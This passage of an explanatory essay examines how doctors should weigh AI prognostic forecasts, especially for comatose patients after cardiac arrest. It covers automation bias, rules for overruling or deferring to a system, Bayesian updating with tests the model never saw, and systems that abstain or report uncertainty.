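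The dermatology study gives similar evidence about sources. Three physicians rated each of 192 answers, and for 38 answers, at least two of the three found that none of the sources shown supported the answer. The model still got 25 of those 38 right. It presumably relied on its training for these, so the sources did not show the doctor where the answers came from.

A written explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its forecast can still be useful if it cites facts the doctor can check, such as absent pupil reactions. But confirming that the pupils do not react would not show that the forecast was sound.

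### Catching errors by thinking about the patient

Doctors can sometimes improve on bad advice without studying the model. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared ways of presenting advice but did not test explanations. They asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for difficult cases of sepsis. Five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

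The AI was good on average but poor in difficult cases. If physicians had always followed its single recommended treatment, only 31.8% of their choices would have been optimal. Physicians using the AI chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without it, though this improvement was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment. But they also copied poor recommendations about as readily as good ones, so they still showed automation bias.

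Other formats that the researchers expected to encourage independent thought did worse. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid made optimal choices 42.9% of the time. Several physicians who saw a single recommendation said it made them think harder about the patient, and one felt as if they were being watched. The researchers suspect that the more complicated formats diverted attention from the patient to the software. Elaborate explanations could also distract physicians from the patient.

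### What clinicians ask for

Surveys in which clinicians say they want explanations do not always establish what clinicians mean by "explanation". Schopp and colleagues interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland about implants that read brain signals and use AI to adjust electrical stimulation. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm. Only three spontaneously expressed interest in formal explanation tools, such as a ranking of the most influential inputs.

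They were more interested in the data and in how the output would affect patients. Some asked whether the training data included patients like their own, and nine agreed that charts summarising those data would help. Eleven had concerns about the output, including its safety and whether it benefited patients. Seven wanted firm limits to stop the device from doing something dangerous. One suggested linking to the published research behind a model's decisions. The group is small and works with a different technology, but a family might ask similar questions about a coma forecast, and a good validation report could answer many of them.

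The clinicians were more likely to trust a system whose recommendations matched their own reasoning or gut feeling. This preference is a poor guide for designers, because a doctor who trusts a system only when it agrees with her will get no help with her own mistakes.

One interviewee described a project in which a hormone level was statistically important to an algorithm's predictions. The data scientist was pleased with the finding, but the clinician recognised it as nonsense, because the hormone level only indicated that a patient was taking a drug that doctors gave only to the very sick. Here, information about what drove the predictions did expose a flaw, but this happened during research, when the clinician had time to question the finding and before any doctor had to use a prediction to decide about a patient.

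## When to second-guess an output

The clinician who recognised the hormone finding as nonsense had time to think about it. A doctor on a ward gets one output about one patient, and if it conflicts with her own judgement, she has to decide what to do, sometimes within the hour.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines the usual answers to what a doctor should do when they disagree with an AI system, which are to defer to it, overrule it, or ask a second doctor. It tests each on an invented case. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut arrives short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drug and watch the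 patient closely. A clot in the lung can kill, blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and the guidelines do not settle which risk is worse when the clot is this small.

Deferring makes most sense when the system is more accurate than the doctor and she has no information that the system lacks, the situation Bjerring and Busch assumed. Deferring is also quick. The philosopher Thomas Grote and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens imagine a dermatologist and a system that are equally confident in different diagnoses. They think deferring would be reasonable in that case, because the system has probably learned from several experts.

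Dr Parker has evidence the system lacks, because she has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues also complain that researchers exaggerate how often AI outperforms doctors. Microsoft's diagnostic study weakens that complaint, but Pozzi and colleagues' point about missing evidence still holds, since even a very accurate system can lack a crucial fact.

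Letting doctors overrule an AI keeps a person responsible and allows them to stop errors they can see. But many guidelines, like the AI Act, grant the power to override without explaining when to use it, so a doctor could discard a good forecast simply because she dislikes computers. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the potential harm with an accident at the Alton Towers theme park in England, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after someone overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system. They note that hardly anyone has studied similar harm in medicine. Hospitals may overlook it because they investigate a machine's fatal error more readily than they ask whether a patient would have lived if the doctor had followed the machine's advice.

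*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". If the system confirms the doctor's diagnosis, she can go ahead. If it contradicts her, she must consult another doctor. She can exchange reasons with a colleague but not with an opaque system. Without a colleague, she would have to either adopt a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. Under this rule, the hospital pays for a second doctor only when there is a conflict.

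Dr Parker may not have time to consult her colleague, who might recommend yet another treatment. Doctors in a coma unit usually have time, but a colleague may not settle the question for them either. In nearly half of the uncertain cases that Elmer and colleagues put to their panel, the experts disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was at least 1%.

A more serious weakness is that the rule treats agreement as safe. Suppose the doctor gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts wrong and the system gets 50 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they make the same mistake about five patients and disagree about 140. If the system learned from the decisions of doctors like her, they might make the same mistake about 30 patients and disagree about only 90. The hospital would then ask for fewer second opinions and miss six times as many shared errors.

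In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand replied to Kempt and Nagel that agreement between a doctor and the system needs justifying as much as disagreement does. This matters particularly for life support, because treatment is most likely to end when both predict a poor outcome. A hospital that can't get a second opinion on every case should probably prioritize these.

The doctor could also defeat the rule by looking at the system's answer first and fitting her own to it, as Kempt and Nagel warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021). One remedy they mention is software that reacts only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

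Pozzi and colleagues recommend that the doctor first find out why she and the system disagree. The two may have different evidence, weight the same evidence differently, or prioritize different risks. The full dose guards against the clot and Dr Parker's plan guards against a bleed, so both are cautious. Once she knows the reason, she can order another test, repeat a doubtful one, or choose a treatment in between, such as a short course of the drug. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol, because disagreements vary too much and both sides may be wrong.

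This is good advice when a doctor has options between the two plans. But a compromise can be worse than either plan, and there is no partial way to withdraw a ventilator. The closest alternative is to continue for a few days and test again. Without a protocol, two patients with the same forecast may also get different care depending on who is on duty. A hospital could limit this by setting the questions a doctor must answer before acting on or rejecting an output, while leaving the answers to her.

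### When a doctor feels bound to comply

A doctor may have the power to overrule a system but be unable to do so responsibly. *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) argues that relying on a system becomes harmful when the doctor cannot assess an output on the spot and is therefore morally obliged to follow it. Ignoring the output would expose the patient to a risk that the doctor could not justify at the time.

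An alarm might warn that a patient who looks well is developing sepsis. The doctor cannot check the warning before the infection would become dangerous, so she gives antibiotics. If this happens every night, the system is in effect making the decision, whatever the hospital's rules say about human control. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven look for a remedy in the design of the doctor's working environment, which could include ways to check an output quickly.

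The argument for complying is strongest when complying is the safer choice. An unnecessary dose of antibiotics usually does less harm than untreated sepsis. But if the output is a forecast that a comatose man will not wake, his doctor can easily justify continuing treatment while she investigates. The fact that she cannot assess the forecast is then a reason to wait. She might still feel bound to comply if the hospital made her defend every decision to keep treating such a patient, or if she feared liability for ignoring the software.

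### The broken leg

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, which usually did at least as well. He also described a case in which anyone should abandon the formula. It gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no input for broken legs, and the injury outweighs everything it does include.

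A broken leg is a good reason to reject a forecast that someone will go to the cinema, because it is rare, easy to verify and clearly relevant. A doctor may mistakenly treat much weaker facts the same way. If a model's yes-or-no forecasts are right 90% of the time, rejecting some of them improves accuracy only if more than half of those she rejects are wrong. She therefore has to identify patients for whom the model errs more than five times as often as usual, and a vague feeling that a patient is different will rarely be enough to do that.

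The economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about bail. They reported in 2023 that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' override decisions were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

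In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, either the physician or the language model, but not both, was initially right in 219 answers. The physicians rejected 31 wrong answers from the model and 61 right ones, and ended up right in 141 cases. They would have been right in 171 if they had always followed the model, and in 48 if they had never changed their minds. In the sepsis trial by Sivaraman and colleagues, by contrast, departing from the advice helped a great deal because the system did poorly on the trial's difficult cases.

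For coma, there is hardly any evidence on how often clinicians are right when they overrule an AI. *Multimodal contrastive prognostication framework* (2026) describes CLAIR, an AI system that can use a CT scan taken on the first day to forecast recovery. In a structured evaluation, clinicians suggested that its help reduced errors in prognosis, but this does not show how often they were right when they rejected its output.

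The requirement that more than half of the rejected forecasts be wrong also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. A hospital with a 1% cut-off treats a lost recovery as 99 times as bad as prolonged treatment without benefit. A doctor there is right to override a forecast of no recovery whenever she has good grounds for putting the chance of recovery above 1%, even if nearly all the patients she keeps treating die anyway and her overrides are therefore nearly all wrong by a simple count.

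### Unfamiliar patients and faulty recordings

Every patient differs in some way from those in the validation study, so a difference is a reason for doubt only if it could change how the inputs relate to the outcome. A man two years older than anyone in the study is probably close enough. But the difference matters if a woman's heart stopped after an overdose, because the drug may be suppressing her EEG. If the study had no patients like her, the forecast's published error rate may not apply, and the doctor can't tell whether the forecast is too low or too high. The doctor should then give it little weight and rely on the judgment she would have made without it.

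A faulty input is easier to handle because the doctor can often correct it and run the model again. *DeepCRI* (2026) describes an EEG network of the same name that continuously updates its forecast during the first 36 hours after a cardiac arrest. Its forecast becomes final only after sustained, consistent evidence, so a brief disturbance cannot decide the result. But it wrongly predicted a poor outcome for one patient in its external test, and the researchers found that leftover electrical signals from muscles had contributed. A technician might have recognised those signals in the raw recording without knowing anything about the network.

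Sedation is harder to correct for, because the drugs can take days to clear. The American Heart Association's 2025 diagram of prognostic signs lists burst suppression as unfavourable only from 72 hours, and only if the patient is not sedated. No comparable rule exists for a network's features, so a doctor has good reason to doubt a forecast of a poor outcome for a heavily sedated patient and to repeat the recording later.

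### A fact the model never received

For their coma models, Shen and colleagues list inputs such as age, sex, the circumstances of the arrest and early examination findings, but no EEG, brain scan or blood test. A doctor who has seen the patient's scan therefore has information that the models did not receive. The experts whose estimates were used for comparison also had such information, which may explain part of the 41-point gap between their estimates and the forecasts of the network trained without those estimates.

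Arithmetic can show how far a test result the model did not see should change its forecast. Suppose a network that reads only the EEG gives a woman a 0.5% chance of recovery, and a blood test then shows a normal level of neuron-specific enolase. Suppose also that, among patients with EEGs like hers, a normal level is eight times as common in those who recover as in those who do not. Her 0.5% chance equals odds of 1 to 199. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 199, or a chance of about 3.9%. If the cut-off for predicting a poor outcome is 1%, the blood test moves her from below it to above it.

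Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 20,000 patients with a forecast of 0.5%, 100 will recover.

| Enolase level | Recover | Do not recover | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 995 | 3.9% |
| Raised | 60 | 18,905 | 0.3% |

The second row is easy to forget. If a normal level raises the forecast, an elevated level has to lower it, so a doctor who adjusts only after good news will be too hopeful on average.

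As with the man who moved away from pain, the finding must add information that the model's inputs lack, and often only part of its information is new. Patients with normal enolase levels tend to have less brain damage and therefore better EEGs, so the network's forecasts already reflect some of the difference. The ratio might be 8 among all comatose patients but only 1.5 among those with EEGs like hers. Her chance would then rise from 0.5% to about 0.75%, which is still below the cut-off. A doctor who multiplied by 8 would count the overlap twice. Raising a forecast from 0.5% to 1% takes a ratio of about 2 among patients with similar EEGs.

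Studies that test one sign at a time do not provide that ratio. Researchers have to test the finding among patients with similar forecasts, and enough of those patients have to stay on treatment for some to recover. *High density EEG and deep learning outcome prediction on the first day* (Pelentritou, Gruaz and Iten, 2026) assessed how far a network's forecasts complement clinical prognosis, using EEGs from three Swiss hospitals. Without such a study for the finding, a doctor can make only a rough adjustment, but she can still check whether her conclusion holds with a much smaller ratio than she first assumed.

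Sometimes the new fact is a conflicting result from another test. Zubler and Tzovara (2023) describe patients in a "gray zone", whose EEG does not allow an accurate forecast or conflicts with other tests. If a network predicts from the EEG that a patient will not recover, but the scan and reflexes look good, the conflict is a reason to check the recording for faults.

### Near the cut-off, or between models

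A forecast of a 0.9% chance of recovery falls below a 1% cut-off and one of 1.1% falls above it, but no hospital could show that the difference is real. To measure the true recovery rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, a hospital would need about 38,000 patients with such forecasts, all kept on treatment.

A small error near the cut-off matters little, because the harms of stopping and continuing balance at the cut-off and neither choice is much worse close to it. With the same 99-to-1 weighting, stopping at a true chance of 1.1% is a fortieth as bad as stopping at 5%. The doctor should worry more about whether the true chance could be 5% when the output is 0.9%. A good AUC does not rule this out, as the networks of Shen and colleagues showed.

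Comparing several models can reveal this kind of uncertainty, as it did when Schoeffer and colleagues tested ten versions. For 202 of the 1,650 patients, the version that counted every withdrawal as a poor outcome gave a chance of 1% or less, while the version that copied outcomes from similar patients gave more than 10%. A doctor who saw only the lower figure would have had no warning that another version gave a much higher one.

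Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. The versions trained on each expert rating separately and on the average rating never conflicted in this way about any patient, as expected, since they had learned from nearly the same labels. If a hospital wants a second model as a check, it should choose one that makes different assumptions about the patients who died after withdrawal. When the two models conflict, the doctor should tell the family that the forecast depends on an assumption nobody can verify. She should not simply average the results, because the average of 1% and 70% may not be any patient's actual chance.

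### What it costs to wait

An irreversible decision makes a mistake in the forecast more harmful, though no more likely. It also makes later information more valuable, because a family that continues treatment today can still stop on Friday.

The value of waiting depends on the forecast chance of recovery. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with a 0.5% chance, five would recover. If three more days of treatment revealed three of those five, the wait would require 3,000 days of intensive care, or 1,000 days for each person saved. If the chance were 3.9%, as for the woman with the normal blood test, the same wait would save about 23 people, or one for about every 130 days of care. Waiting is much easier to defend at 3.9% than at 0.5%, where a hospital might reasonably hesitate.

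Waiting those days can also do harm. The patient may suffer, and another patient may need the bed. Some patients also begin to breathe without the ventilator, and turning it off would then no longer let them die. A man who had said he would never want to live with severe brain damage may survive with it. A doctor who recommends waiting should say that it can have irreversible results too.

A long coma is not in itself a reason to give up. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh found that a coma's length predicts how well patients function in the short term but not how long they live, and that people can survive well after the acute phase even if the coma was prolonged.

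Doctors who wait can also still use an early output. The review *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* recommends waiting at least 72 hours before analysing prognostic signs, but then including EEG findings from the first hours. A team could likewise keep a network's early forecast and read it alongside the later tests. If the forecast is poor on the first day but better by the third, the change may be more informative than either forecast alone.

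In other illnesses, waiting may be the dangerous choice. A clot in the lung can kill within hours, so Dr Parker needs to ask which option would make it easiest to change her decision later. Close monitoring allows that only if the patient stays stable.

### Whether hopeful forecasts deserve the same doubt

Doctors already apply different standards to good and bad signs. In the American Heart Association's diagram, a continuous EEG without abnormal discharges counts as favourable within the first 72 hours, whereas most of the unfavourable signs count only later. The results for DeepCRI show why a hopeful forecast still needs checking. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients:

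| DeepCRI's forecast | Internal test: good outcome | Internal test: poor outcome | External test: good outcome | External test: poor outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 108 | 19 | 41 | 19 |
| Undecided | 6 | 34 | 19 | 48 |
| Poor | 0 | 52 | 1 | 39 |

In the external test, 19 of the 60 hopeful forecasts (32%) were wrong, compared with one of the 40 poor ones. The hopeful forecasts were therefore less reliable, even though they were less dangerous. The poor forecasts are also less safe than they look. Because only 61 patients in the external test recovered, the true rate of false predictions of poor outcome could be almost 9%. And if doctors withdrew life support from any patient with a poor forecast, the researchers could not have discovered that the forecast was wrong.

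A doctor should doubt optimistic and pessimistic forecasts equally. If she looks for faults only in the pessimistic ones, she will miss errors in the optimistic ones and give families figures that are too high. She will also be quicker to notice muscle signals in a recording that looks hopeless than in one that looks encouraging.

When deciding how to act, a doctor should doubt a poor forecast more than a hopeful one. If a hopeful forecast is wrong, further treatment usually reveals the error, but a wrong poor forecast can lead her to end the treatment that would have revealed it. She can reasonably continue treatment for a few days on weak evidence of recovery and still require much stronger evidence before she advises stopping. But she should not present the weak evidence to the family as a promise, because they may spend weeks waiting for a recovery that was never likely.

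### Systems that decline to answer

DeepCRI leaves a patient unclassified if the evidence never becomes strong enough in either direction. This happened to 18% of patients in the internal test and 40% in the external one. The increase may be partly a good sign, since a network should classify patients less often at unfamiliar hospitals. But leaving more patients unclassified did not prevent every problem there, as the network recognised only 67% of the patients who recovered, compared with 95% in the internal test.

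Families can also easily misread "undecided" as "probably hopeless." In the external test, 19 of the 67 undecided patients (28%) had a good outcome. Hospitals should report how such patients fared along with the label.

A system can also avoid errors by rarely giving a definite answer. In *conformal prediction*, the software outputs a set of possible answers, and developers adjust it so that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) applies this method to recordings of the womb's electrical activity. The sets contained the true answer close to 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them included both possible answers, premature and not premature.

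A set with both answers cannot be wrong, so all the errors must be among the 27.3% of outputs with a single answer. If exactly 10% of all outputs were wrong, then about 37% of the single answers were. A doctor who heard "90% coverage" and then received a single answer would probably trust it far too much. She needs to know how often the system abstains and how accurate its single answers are, and the paper recommends reporting both.

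Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, suggest that systems should show how uncertain their outputs are, flag missing data, and mark questions outside their scope, such as those that depend on a patient's own experience. They add that too much caution can also mislead when the evidence is strong. If every forecast carried a warning, the warnings would soon stop affecting decisions.

Schoeffer is developing a system that would estimate how uncertain a coma patient's situation is, rather than predict recovery. According to the University of Groningen's *Jakob Schoeffer in Ukrant* (2025), it would use confusing signs from the body and the way doctors assessed earlier cases. A doctor about to recommend withdrawing treatment might see that similar patients had been very hard to judge, and reconsider. In their study of the ten versions, Schoeffer and colleagues had similarly suggested predicting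 whether experts would agree about a patient, or how much a forecast depends on arbitrary design choices, and using the result to prompt a second opinion.

Basing the uncertainty score on expert disagreement avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because developers can observe whether experts agree even if they cannot observe whether a patient would have woken. They could test the system by asking a new panel about new patients. But experts can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all learned from the same deaths after treatment was withdrawn. A low uncertainty score would therefore show only that doctors tend to agree about such patients, and a tired team might take it as permission to stop.

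The system might also send many patients for review. Based on Elmer and colleagues' figures, even a perfect predictor of whether experts disagree about the 1% threshold would flag nearly half of the uncertain cases. That may be the right number to flag, but a hospital would need enough specialists to review them.

As of September 2025, Schoeffer was still developing the system with the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and had given no performance figures. He thought restrictions on such high-risk decisions might keep hospitals from ever using it.
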